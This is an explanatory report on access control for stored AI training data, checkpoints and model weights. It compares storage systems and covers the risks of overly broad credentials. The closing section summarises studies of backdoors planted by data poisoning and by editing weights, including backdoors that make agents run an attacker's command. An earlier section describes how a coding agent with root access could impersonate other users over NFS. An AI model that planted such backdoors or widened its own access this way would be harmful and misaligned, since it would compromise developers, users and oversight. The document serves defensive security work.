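# Authorisation for Stored Model Weights, Checkpoints and Training Data

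## What is stored, and the two questions asked of every request

Authorisation is the part of computer security that determines whether a particular person or program may carry out a particular operation on a particular object, such as reading or overwriting a file. It differs from authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request. Any shared computer system needs both. They are especially important to developers of AI models, because their most expensive product is a set of files, and a copy of those files works as well as the original. A storage system can authenticate requesters carefully but restrict them so little that one valid credential (a password, key, certificate or token) gives access to everything in the store.

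### Training data, checkpoints and weights

In *LLM training without a parallel file system*, the storage engineer Lockwood follows the files of a large language model from collection to deployment. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, collect text, images and video. For the largest models, this raw material can come to hundreds or thousands of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Other programs then filter it, remove duplicates and convert the rest into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. This shrinks the data by a factor of ten to a thousand. Lockwood gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes. "Training data" usually means this prepared set. Developers keep it because they will train on it again and rebuilding it would mean repeating the whole clean-up. Some of it may come from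 an outside owner under a licence that limits who may see it.

Training repeats one short cycle: load a batch of tokens, run it through the model, slightly adjust the model's numbers, called weights, and synchronise the new values across all the processors. The weights and the model's code are enough to run the model. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they fill about 810 gigabytes, roughly a seventy-fifth of the space that the training tokens take. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, classes weights as the core intellectual property of an AI system and recommends that developers restrict access to them by role and privilege.

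A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, usually with the state of the optimiser (the running statistics the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustment). Processors fail often in a run that uses thousands of them, and a checkpoint lets the run resume from where it last saved. In the scheme Lockwood describes, the training program copies the weights into ordinary memory after every step, to a neighbouring machine's disk less often, and to shared storage about every ten minutes, so even a catastrophic failure loses only about ten minutes of work. Llama 3 405B trained for 54 days. Saving to shared storage every ten minutes for that long would produce nearly 7,800 checkpoints. Nobody will approve that many individually, so a program needs standing permission to write them.

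Researchers also read checkpoints to measure the model's progress, and at the end somebody chooses one for use. In this report, promotion means marking a checkpoint as fit for deployment or release. Promotion changes the status of the weights more than their content. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly the finished model, and anyone who can read it can run it. After promotion, inference servers (the machines that answer users' queries) load the weights from shared storage and do not need to change them.

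Training datasets, model weights and checkpoints often sit in one place. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing for AI, recommends its object storage for all three. Object storage keeps whole files under names and delivers them over the network. Using one store is convenient, but a credential for the entire store then gives access to all three.

### An example laboratory

A small invented laboratory will make the permissions easier to count. It stores four objects:

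- D1, a dataset of web text;
- D2, a medical dataset under licence from a hospital group;
- C, the series of checkpoints from the current training run;
- W, the release weights.

Seven parties make requests. Ana is a researcher who designs and starts training runs. Ben is the data curator. The other five are programs: a training job, an evaluation job that tests checkpoints, an inference server, a release service that turns a chosen checkpoint into release weights, and a coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs code for Ana.

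Security engineers call each of the seven a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so "the unit of accountability". A principal need not be human. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows for "non-person entities" such as autonomous services, provided every operation is on behalf of some person or organisation with the authority for it. The coding agent does not fit this condition perfectly, because it acts on Ana's behalf but Ana does not choose each thing it does. A NIST official told GovCIO Media, in *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity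 Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, that software agents will need new controls, and that NIST was still exploring whether existing standards could govern their access rights or whether new frameworks would be necessary. In the example, the agent has its own identity rather than using Ana's.

### One request, from credential to log entry

Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, gives the shortest definitions: determining the source of a request is authentication, and deciding whether to accept the request is authorisation. (Saltzer and Schroeder used "authorise" for something slightly different, the act of granting access in advance. Here it means the decision about a request.)

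Suppose the evaluation job has to test a checkpoint from C.

1. The job sends the storage service a request to read the checkpoint, and attaches a credential. Let it be a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it.
2. The service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, and looks up the principal to which it belongs. The result is an identity, "evaluation job". Authentication ends here.
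3. The policy enforcement point, the component that admits or stops requests, passes on the identity, the operation, the name of the object and any relevant circumstances, such as the time, to the policy decision point, the component that evaluates the rules.
4. The policy decision point looks for a rule that covers the case, finds one that lets the evaluation job read C, and returns "allow".
5. The enforcement point sends the checkpoint. Had the decision been "deny", it would have sent an error message.
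6. The service records the time, the principal, the operation, the object and the decision in a log.

The names for the two policy components come from Hu and colleagues. Commercial systems follow much the same order. According to *Policy evaluation logic*, in the manual for Amazon's cloud, AWS authenticates the principal, uses the context of the request to determine which policies apply, and then evaluates them. A few services, including S3 storage, accept some anonymous requests without authentication, so authorisation can run without an identity. MIT's course notes *Architecting a secure system* explain why the log entry is useful even though it comes after the fact. A host will often allow requests by mistake, and a record of what each principal requested helps to limit the damage.

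The same job could send the same token with a request to read D2, the medical dataset. The token is still genuine, and authentication again correctly identifies the requester. Step 4 alone determines whether the service releases the medical records. If the only rule there is that any authenticated principal may do anything, the service will release them.

With four objects and two operations, reading and writing, there are eight (object, operation) pairs that a credential might permit. The set of pairs it does permit is the credential's reach. Each pair is either permitted or not, so the evaluation job has 2⁸ = 256 possible reaches, from no access to full access. Knowing for certain that a request comes from the evaluation job does not rule out any of them.

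Better authentication therefore cannot replace authorisation. The latest revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments, sets requirements for checking who people are, authenticating them, and passing that result between organisations. A laboratory that followed it to the letter would still have all 256 options open. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

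Rules about the evaluation job do, however, depend on the system's ability to recognise that job. A thief with a copy of the job's token will pass step 2 and can then do whatever the rules permit the job to do, which might be one pair or all eight.

### The access matrix

The standard picture of such rules is a table. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes an "access matrix" with a row for each domain (roughly, each principal) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations that the domain may perform on the object. In Lampson's example, when domain *d* tries to read file *n*, the program that handles files checks the cell for *d* and *n*, and refuses if "read" is not listed there.

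The same paper separates identity from permission. In one of Lampson's idealised systems, programs communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each one. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot change the first number. Within the model, this authentication cannot be defeated, but the recipient still has to decide what program 6389 may do.

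In symbols, the decision is a function

*f*(principal, operation, object, context) → allow or deny.

In Lampson's matrix, which has no context, the answer is "allow" exactly when the operation appears in the cell for that principal and object. Later models added context, which Hu and colleagues call "environment conditions", giving time, location and threat level as examples. The laboratory might let the evaluation job read C only while an evaluation is on the schedule, so two identical requests an hour apart could get different answers.

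Here is the laboratory's matrix, with only the permissions that the work requires.

| Principal | D1 (web text) | D2 (medical) | C (checkpoints) | W (release weights) | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, researcher | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Ben, data curator | read, write | read, write | – | – | 4 |
| Training job | read | read | read, write | – | 4 |
| Evaluation job | – | – | read | – | 1 |
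| Inference server | – | – | – | read | 1 |
| Release service | – | – | read | write | 2 |
| Coding agent | read | – | – | – | 1 |

Seven principals, four objects and two operations make 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 possible permissions, of which the laboratory needs 13. If every principal instead held an unrestricted credential, which lets its holder read and write everything in the store, all 56 permissions would be granted and 43 would be unnecessary. The number of principals able to read the medical data would rise from two to seven, and the number able to write to the release weights would rise from one to seven.

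Ana's row is empty, even though she is the senior person in the story, because her work is to start jobs, and the jobs do the reading and writing. A credential on her laptop that opened D2 would add a way to lose D2 without helping her do that work.

Her zero needs two qualifications. The first is that the matrix leaves out the right to change the matrix itself. Lampson included this right in his scheme, where a domain with "owner" access to an object can add permissions on that object for other domains. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this complicates a simple question such as whether a certain O'Hara could access file X. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of those who do, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. If Ana can edit the table, the dashes in her row do little to restrict her.

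The other qualification is that Ana chooses the code that the training job runs. The job may read D2 and write C, so carelessly or dishonestly written code could copy medical records into a checkpoint, where the evaluation job and the release service could read them. The rules would allow every request in that chain. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control over information after its release as a separate and harder goal, and found that few systems attempted it and that their mechanisms were incomplete. One system of the time, ADEPT, labelled each new file with the highest classification of anything that had gone into it. Under that rule, C would carry D2's restrictions from the first training step. The matrix has no such feature, and the 13 permissions describe only direct access.

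Having only two operations is also a simplification. "Write" here covers adding a new checkpoint, overwriting an old one and deleting the entire series, but a real store can usually permit each of these separately.

### Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They offered them more as warnings than as absolute rules, so somebody should look closely at why a design violates one. Three of the principles apply directly to the matrix.

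Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. It is the reason to prefer 13 permissions to 56. The main benefit the two authors claimed was modest, a limit on the damage from an accident or error, and it needs no villain: a bug in the evaluation job cannot corrupt a checkpoint that the job has no permission to write. They added a benefit for investigators. If someone has tampered with W, the laboratory has one principal to examine, the release service, where unrestricted credentials would leave it with seven. (It would also have to ask who could change the rules.)

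Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses a request unless a rule permits it. The argument for this, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to E. Glaser in 1965, is that people notice a mistaken refusal more readily than a mistaken permission. Suppose the laboratory acquires a new dataset, D3, and forgets to write any rules for it. If the default is refusal, the next training run that needs D3 stops with an error, Ana complains, and Ben adds the missing rule. If the default is permission, all seven principals can read and overwrite D3 from the first day, and because nothing breaks, nobody has reason to notice. Current systems largely refuse by default. AWS's *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access* gives refusal as the default and lets an explicit "deny" override any "allow". The one exception to the default is the account's root user,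 who has full access from the start. A default of refusal does not protect against an over-generous rule. If someone writes "all principals may read and write all objects", that rule permits every request and the default never applies.

Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. AI training makes the principle somewhat harder to apply. In Lockwood's account, a training job reads its dataset from shared storage once, at the start, and spreads copies over its machines' local disks so that the processors don't have to wait for the network. In a run the size of Llama 3 405B, those disks have room for hundreds of copies of the full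 training set. The shared store can check the initial read strictly. But if the hospital group withdraws its licence for D2 halfway through the run, and Ben deletes the training job's permission within the minute, the job continues to read the local copies unless the machines themselves enforce the change.

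## How file systems, object stores and model hubs decide who may read and write

The example laboratory's matrix of 13 permissions relies on the store to tell the seven principals apart and to attach a separate rule to each of D1, D2, C and W. Storage products vary a lot in how well they do both, and a laboratory will usually have more than one product. CoreWeave recommends a shared file system for home directories and team workspaces, alongside the object store for datasets and weights, and suggests copying data from the object store to the file system when a program needs it as files. The file system's rules then apply to the copy, however strict the object store's rules were.

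### NFS and the stated user number

The Network File System (NFS) lets a machine use files on a remote server as though they were on its own disk. The machine first mounts the file system, which attaches it to the machine's directory tree. Programs then open, read and write the files as usual, subject to Unix permissions. Each file has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. To apply these permissions, the server needs the user number (UID) and group numbers behind each request.

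Under AUTH_SYS, the usual NFS method, the client machine sends the server the user's numeric user and group IDs. The server's administrator can limit which machines may mount the file system, but the server does not verify who is using them. Red Hat's *The AUTH_SYS authentication method* rates the method as less secure for this reason. Noveck (2026), in *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols*, a working draft for the body that maintains the NFS standard, says that AUTH_SYS identifies the user but that nothing authenticates that identification. AUTH_SYS is still the default on Linux servers, although the manual page that Arch Linux publishes describes it as having "no cryptographic security".

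Suppose the laboratory puts all four objects on one NFS server, gives each principal its own UID, and sets the file permissions to match the matrix. The coding agent's UID can read D1 and nothing else. But the agent also has root (administrator) rights on its own machine so that it can install software. Root can switch to any other user on that machine, and Red Hat's *File Permissions*, from an older manual, notes that this gives root access to any file on the share. If the machine may mount the whole store, the agent could use Ben's UID to read and write D1 and D2, the training job's UID to access C, and the UID of the inference server or the release service to access W. Its access would grow from one (object, operation) pair to all eight, although nobody has changed a permission or stolen a password.

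By default, Linux servers treat requests from UID 0, which is root's number, as coming from a powerless account called "nobody". This is known as root squashing, and it protects files that only root may open. It doesn't help in the example, because the requests arrive under Ben's number. The problem can also occur without root access. Red Hat's *File permissions on exported file systems* warns that two users who happen to have the same UID on different client machines can modify each other's files.

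IETF's *NFSv4 Security Needs* (2020), an earlier draft, argues that AUTH_SYS may be acceptable on an isolated data-centre network if administrators control the software on every machine and have kept all attackers out. Those conditions are fairly realistic for a server room run by one team, but much less so for a cluster where researchers and AI agents run code of their own choosing, often as root. AUTH_SYS will probably remain in use for a long time. Noveck calls the standard's earlier treatment of it a mistake, but expects the new text to say that clients "SHOULD NOT" use it unprotected, rather than "MUST NOT", which would make existing products non-compliant.

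Kerberos is a stronger alternative, in which a user or program proves its identity to a central server and receives an encrypted ticket. The NFS server can verify this ticket instead of relying on the client machine to identify the user. On Linux, the setting `krb5` authenticates the user, `krb5i` also detects altered messages, and `krb5p` also encrypts them. Every NFS version 4 product must support Kerberos, but its use is optional.

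With Kerberos, root on the agent's machine can no longer forge a request from Ben. It can still use any ticket Ben has left on that machine, and an unattended training job usually has a key file on disk to renew its tickets. The laboratory would therefore also have to keep the agent off the training machines. An easier step is to run NFS over TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, and have the machines authenticate each other when they connect. The server can then verify that it is connected to the agent's machine, but it still accepts whichever UID that machine sends.

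### Lustre and Ceph

Lustre is a parallel file system that spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read at once. It also uses UIDs, but administrators can add rules about machines, which Lustre calls node maps. *Mapping UIDs and GIDs with Nodemap*, a chapter of the Lustre manual, defines a node map as a group of clients specified by ranges of network identifiers, such as 192.168.7.121@tcp. The caller presents a network address and a UID, and the group determines what access the UID gives.

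Two properties of the group matter most, and Vef's *Lustre Nodemap Update* (2025) shows their effect in a flow chart. The "admin" property determines whether root keeps its powers. For other users, "trusted" determines whether Lustre accepts the stated UID unchanged. Without "trusted", Lustre looks for a rule that maps the UID to another, and squashes the user to a low-privilege account if it finds none. Buisson's *Lustre Nodemap Update* (2024) explains that the administrator can also have Lustre refuse unmapped users altogether. Clients that match no group fall into a default one, and the manual's default for them is "nobody". All this applies only once the administrator has enabled the feature.

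Node maps can deal with much of the root problem. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, describes how to isolate one tenant of a shared system. The tenant's machines can mount only its own directory, and Lustre adds 100,000 to its users' UIDs, so user 1000 becomes user 101000 on disk and cannot coincide with anybody else's user. If the laboratory put the coding agent's machine in a group that can mount only D1, root on that machine could still claim to be Ben but could not mount D2.

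The weak point is the reliance on client addresses. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* says that the address checks on its managed Lustre are "best effort" and don't guarantee security, because a client may be able to impersonate another address. Google tells customers to rely on firewalls first. Node maps also separate machines, not programs, so an evaluation job and a training job on the same machine share a group. Defaults vary between suppliers of the same software. AWS's *Lustre root squash* says that root squashing is off by default for new file systems on Amazon's managed version.

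Ceph, a distributed storage system, authenticates each client by a secret key and attaches a list of "capabilities" to it. The example in *CephFS Client Capabilities* lists three: reading and writing through the metadata servers, which handle names and directories; reading from the monitors, which track the state of the cluster; and reading and writing on the storage daemons, which hold the contents of files. According to the manual for Ceph's older Jewel release, a client may mount any path in the file system by default. An administrator can restrict a key to one directory.

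However, Ceph's documentation warns that this restriction covers only the directory tree, and that clients can still reach the underlying file data directly. To separate clients fully, the administrator has to place each client's files in a separate namespace within the storage layer and restrict the client's storage capability to that namespace. If the laboratory only confined the agent's key to the D1 directory, the agent could not list D2 but might still read its data.

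Large storage systems use one server to look up a file and others to deliver its bytes. A permission set on the first server has no effect on the others unless somebody has arranged for them to enforce it.

### Object stores and signed links

A client of an S3-style object store holds an access key, which works like a user name, and a secret key. It uses the secret key to calculate a signature for each request. The server repeats the calculation and compares the results, so the secret key never crosses the network. The server then looks for a policy that allows the request.

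MinIO, an object store that follows Amazon's policy format, refuses requests by default and uses the same order of precedence as AWS (*Identity and Access Management*). Its rules specify actions, resources and conditions (*Access Control with Policy Management*). A rule can cover as little as one operation on one object, but most people write rules for a bucket (a named container of objects) or a prefix. Object stores have no true directories, and a prefix is the beginning of an object's name. A rule for the prefix `C/` therefore covers every object whose name starts with `C/`, including checkpoints that do not exist yet. Policies of this kind can easily express all 13 of the laboratory's permissions.

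Some object store mechanisms are coarser. Access control lists, an older mechanism that many stores still support, have a few broad permissions. In Oracle's *Supported S3 ACL Permissions*, WRITE on a bucket lets the holder create, overwrite and delete any object in it. A training job given WRITE so that it can add one checkpoint could therefore delete the whole series. By default only the owner has access, but a single command, such as MinIO's *mc anonymous set*, can open a bucket or prefix to unauthenticated downloads or uploads. VAST Data warns that if customers enable anonymous access and grant WRITE to all users, anyone can store objects in the bucket or delete existing ones.

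An S3 presigned URL is a signed link that lets anyone who has it perform one operation on one object until a set time, provided the signer still has permission for that operation. The link specifies the operation, the object and the expiry time, and includes a signature made with the signer's secret key. Ben could use one to show a hospital auditor a single file from D2 without creating an account. But he can make the link on his laptop without contacting the store, so the store has no list of the links in circulation. When someone uses one, the store ties the request to Ben's key and can't identify the sender.

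Azure's equivalent, the shared access signature, can grant much broader access. It can cover one file, a container (Azure's term for a bucket) or a whole storage account, with any mixture of reading, writing, listing and deleting. A signature made through a user's identity can do no more than that user could, but no person's permissions limit one made with the account's master key. To the person who receives it, a link to one file looks much like a link to the entire account, which is one reason leaks of such links can be so serious.

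### NVIDIA AIStore

NVIDIA's *AIStore* is open-source storage built for AI training. It can hold data itself or serve as a fast layer in front of cloud stores. Machines called proxies receive requests, and machines called targets hold the data. A separate program, AuthN, handles user accounts, roles and tokens. According to NVIDIA's *AuthN service and access control*, a default deployment does not start AuthN, and the program has not had a complete security audit. NVIDIA's command-line guide, *CLI authentication and access control*, still labels it a beta.

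NVIDIA's *Authentication validation* states that the proxies require no token when client authentication is off. Access then depends only on a setting on each bucket, which NVIDIA's *AIS Buckets* lists as `rw` (full access) by default. An operator can make a bucket read-only or forbid deletion, but the setting applies to every caller. On a default installation, anyone who can reach the proxy over the network can therefore read, overwrite and delete data.

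The exposure can extend beyond AIStore's own disks to cloud storage. NVIDIA's *In-depth overview* explains that operators who use AIStore in front of a cloud store supply its targets with cloud credentials. AIStore then adds any cloud bucket those credentials can open the first time somebody requests it. The cloud store checks AIStore's identity and cannot identify the original requester. If the laboratory protected D2 in the cloud with a careful policy but gave a credential for it to an AIStore deployment running without authentication, all seven principals could read the medical records. An optional setting passes presigned S3 requests through to the cloud store so that it can check the original signer.

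With authentication on, the caller presents a token that lists its own permissions. The proxy verifies the signature and the expiry time, then compares the list with the request, and does not consult AuthN at all. A token can carry any of 18 permissions, among them separate ones for reading an object, reading its metadata, writing, appending, deleting, moving and listing. In NVIDIA's example, a user called Alice has a role that can only list. She can see that a file exists, and the cluster refuses when she tries to read it. (One of the 18, PROMOTE, copies files from a target's disk into a bucket. It has nothing to do with promoting a checkpoint.)

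Permissions apply only to a bucket or a whole cluster, so the laboratory would need four buckets. The training job could then have GET on D1 and D2, and GET and PUT, but not DELETE-OBJECT, on C. The shorthand `rw` would be a mistake here because it includes deletion. The built-in Guest role would also be a mistake because it grants read access to every bucket in the cluster, including D2.

Very broad tokens are also easy to make. An `admin` entry skips the token's permission check, leaving only the bucket's own access setting. A cluster entry with no cluster name applies to every cluster that trusts the issuer. The sample token in the documentation sets its user's cluster-wide permissions to 18446744073709551615 (2⁶⁴ − 1), which turns on every permission bit.

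The system also depends on keeping the signing key secret. In the older method, AuthN and the proxies share one secret that can both sign and verify tokens. NVIDIA's *Eliminating Cluster Authentication Risks* (2026) points out that anyone who steals it can issue tokens with any level of access, indefinitely and without alerting the server's owners. NVIDIA now recommends keeping the signing key inside AuthN and giving the proxies a public key that can only verify tokens.

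AIStore divides the work as Ceph does, and only its proxies check tokens. After approving a request, the proxy attaches a marker and redirects the client to a target. In version 5.0 the marker is unsigned, so the target cannot verify that it came from a proxy. AIStore can sign the marker from version 5.1, but operators have to enable signing separately from client authentication. NVIDIA tells operators who don't use signing not to expose the targets' public addresses to untrusted networks.

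### Hugging Face

A model hub is a website where developers publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face, the largest, keeps the files of each model or dataset, and their history, in a repository. Anyone can download from a public repository without a token. A private one is open only to its owner or to members of the organisation that owns it. To download from a "gated" one, users must log in and accept conditions or obtain approval.

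Programs present a user access token, a bearer token that belongs to a person's account. It comes in three types. A read token can read everything the account can read, including private repositories of the person's organisations. A write token can also change everything the account can change. A fine-grained token has only the permissions its creator selects, for chosen repositories or organisations, and cannot exceed the account's own rights.

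If the laboratory kept its four objects in four private repositories and Ben made a write token for a script that updates D1, the script could also rewrite D2 and anything else Ben can edit. A fine-grained token could limit the script to D1, but not to one file or folder within D1, because these tokens grant access to whole repositories. The two older types, read and write, are easier to create, but they apply to every repository Ben can access, not just the one the script needs. A read token is a little safer for integrity but no safer for secrecy, because anyone who obtains a leaked copy can download every private model the account can read.

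### When the check happens

These systems also differ in when they check permissions. Version 3 of NFS checks every read and write, because its server keeps no record of which files are open. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Permission issues*, a copy of part of the standard, says the server checks permission using the user and group numbers it receives on each call. This is close to the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, but it caused trouble for programs written for local disks. There, a program can keep using a file it has opened after somebody changes the permissions, and many programs rely on this. The standard's remedy was to let a file's owner access it regardless of the permissions.

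NFS version 4 has an explicit operation for opening a file, and Noveck describes servers that could check permissions at that point and then allow later reads and writes without checking again. He says this is safe only if users and machines are authenticated and connections are encrypted. He does not decide whether letting access continue after permissions change does more good or harm. AIStore sets a user's permissions even earlier, when AuthN issues the token. If an administrator later narrows the user's role, the existing token still lists the old permissions until it expires or someone revokes it. Object stores check each request, but a single request can be for a very large object.

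Speed is the other reason to check permissions rarely. CoreWeave's *Storage Benchmarking* reports the storage traffic of one customer-scale workload, a model with billions of weights training on 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors. Reads peaked near 70 GiB per second as the job loaded its data, and writes peaked near 50 GiB per second when it saved checkpoints. (A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.) These are a vendor's own figures, from the first two hours of a single job. If each read is 32 MiB, 70 GiB per second is 2,240 reads a second, and a server could easily check permissions on each one. If each read is 4 KiB, it is about 18 million reads a second, far more than the roughly 2 million small operations a second that CoreWeave's test on 64 machines reached in total.

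At that peak rate, a job could read Llama 3 405B's weights in 11 seconds and its training tokens in a little over 13 minutes. Once the job has local copies, withdrawing its read access does not remove them, so somebody has to stop the job and clear its machines' disks.

Withdrawing write access works better because each checkpoint is normally a new file or object, so the job has to make a fresh request to create it, which the store can refuse. If the job saves to shared storage every ten minutes, the refusal would take effect within ten minutes, unless the job holds a token that still grants the permission. The drawback is that the run can no longer save its progress there.

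The last column below shows how much access each system gives a caller just for being recognised or for holding the right string of characters.

| System | What the caller presents | Smallest unit of permission | Default | Where authentication stands in for authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFS with AUTH_SYS | Machine address and a stated UID | File | The usual method on Linux; root squashed | Root on an approved machine can act as any other user |
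| NFS with Kerberos | Ticket | File | Off until configured | Root on a machine can use the tickets and keys present there |
| Lustre node maps | Machine address and a stated UID | Directory for a group of machines, then file | Unmatched machines become "nobody" once the feature is on | A machine in a group with "trusted" and "admin" can act as any user, root included |
| Ceph | Client key | Directory for names, namespace for contents | Any path | A key limited only by path can still reach file contents elsewhere |
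| S3-style object store | Signed request | One operation on one object | Refuse | Only where a policy is too broad; anonymous grants skip both steps |
| Signed link | The link | One object (S3); one file up to a whole account (Azure) | None until a key holder makes one | Holding the link is enough for everything it states |
| AIStore, client authentication off | Nothing | Bucket, the same for all callers | Full access | Reaching the network address is enough; cloud stores see only AIStore's credential |
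| AIStore, client authentication on | Token listing its permissions | Bucket | AuthN not started | An `admin` token skips the permission list; targets do not check tokens |
| Hugging Face read or write token | Token | Everything the account can read or change | Private repositories closed, public ones open | Proof of the account brings all of the account's access |
| Hugging Face fine-grained token | Token | Repository | Only what its creator selects | Only if its creator selects everything |

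## What a credential with full read and write access puts at risk

In the example laboratory, an unrestricted credential permits all eight (object, operation) pairs. The harm depends heavily on the operation. The laboratory cannot take back a copy that a thief has made. It can repair an altered file, but only after somebody notices the change. Deletion is easy to notice, and the laboratory can recover from it if a copy survives where the credential could not reach.

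### Reading: stolen weights and disclosed data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of that spending and can run the model, potentially without any of the developer's safeguards. The review adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely. It reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never find out.

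The laboratory can cancel a stolen credential within minutes, but any weights the thief has already copied will still work. The thief's main practical obstacle is the size of the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who controls an inference server and has to send the weights out over its network. This is harder than stealing customer records because there is so much more to send. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B would take nearly two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and somebody watching outgoing traffic might notice. A model with 8 billion weights would take about two minutes. Compressing the weights makes the theft easier because there is less to send.

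Reading the checkpoints (C) is nearly as serious as reading the weights (W), because a thief needs only one late checkpoint out of thousands. A checkpoint that includes the optimiser's state would also let the thief continue the training. Reading the patient records (D2) mostly harms people outside the laboratory. Patients cannot change their medical histories as they would change a leaked password, and the hospital group can end the licence but that would not get the records back.

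### Writing to the training data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned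 documents through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a fairly harmless behaviour.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably at any model size, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. At the ratio of bytes to tokens in Lockwood's figures for Llama 3 405B, they would fill about 1.6 megabytes. Nobody would notice a change of that size in a 60-terabyte dataset. However, the experiment did not test poisoning in a dataset that large.

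The same team also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The pretraining result shows only that 250 documents can plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Anthropic, in its own account of the work, says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier research had found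 harder to plant.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful planted behaviour: running an attacker's command on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then post-trained each one on only clean data to be an agent that works at the command line. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

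However, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, far more than 420,000. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. A dangerous backdoor can therefore survive clean post-training, but making it reliable in this experiment took a lot of poisoned data.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the agent experiment, larger models were more vulnerable, at least up to 4 billion weights. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested attacks meant to make models favour one named entity over another, and found that larger models retained less of the effect after instruction tuning. The share retained was under 15% at 1.3 billion weights and about 40% at 65 million. The two experiments tested different behaviours and used different training recipes, so both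 results may be right.

Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant hidden tool calls, in which an agent uses an outside program without the user asking. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so adding clean data would not have protected the model.

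Write permission matters here because it removes what Anthropic considers the main limit on attackers, the difficulty of getting documents into the training data at all. An outsider has to publish web pages and hope that a crawler collects them and the filters keep them. Anyone with a credential that can write to D1 can skip those steps. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison. But someone who can write to the finished dataset can add the poison after that inspection.

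Inspecting training data for poisoned examples is not fully reliable. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples too few to plant a backdoor by themselves could plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A reviewer who judges examples one at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of training on the whole set.

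### Writing to the weights

Someone who can write to the stored checkpoints or weights can plant a backdoor without touching the training data. For several years, researchers have made backdoors by editing weights directly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method, BadEdit, that worked on models up to Llama-2-13B and left backdoors that survived later fine-tuning.

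More recent edits are very small and can control agents. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted an attacker's command by changing fewer than ten neurons (small units within a layer of the model). In an agent model with 8 billion weights, they changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons. The altered model predicted the command in at least 98.8% of the recorded tasks that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. A model with 27 billion weights was more resistant. The edit succeeded 51% to 84% of the time, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit it.

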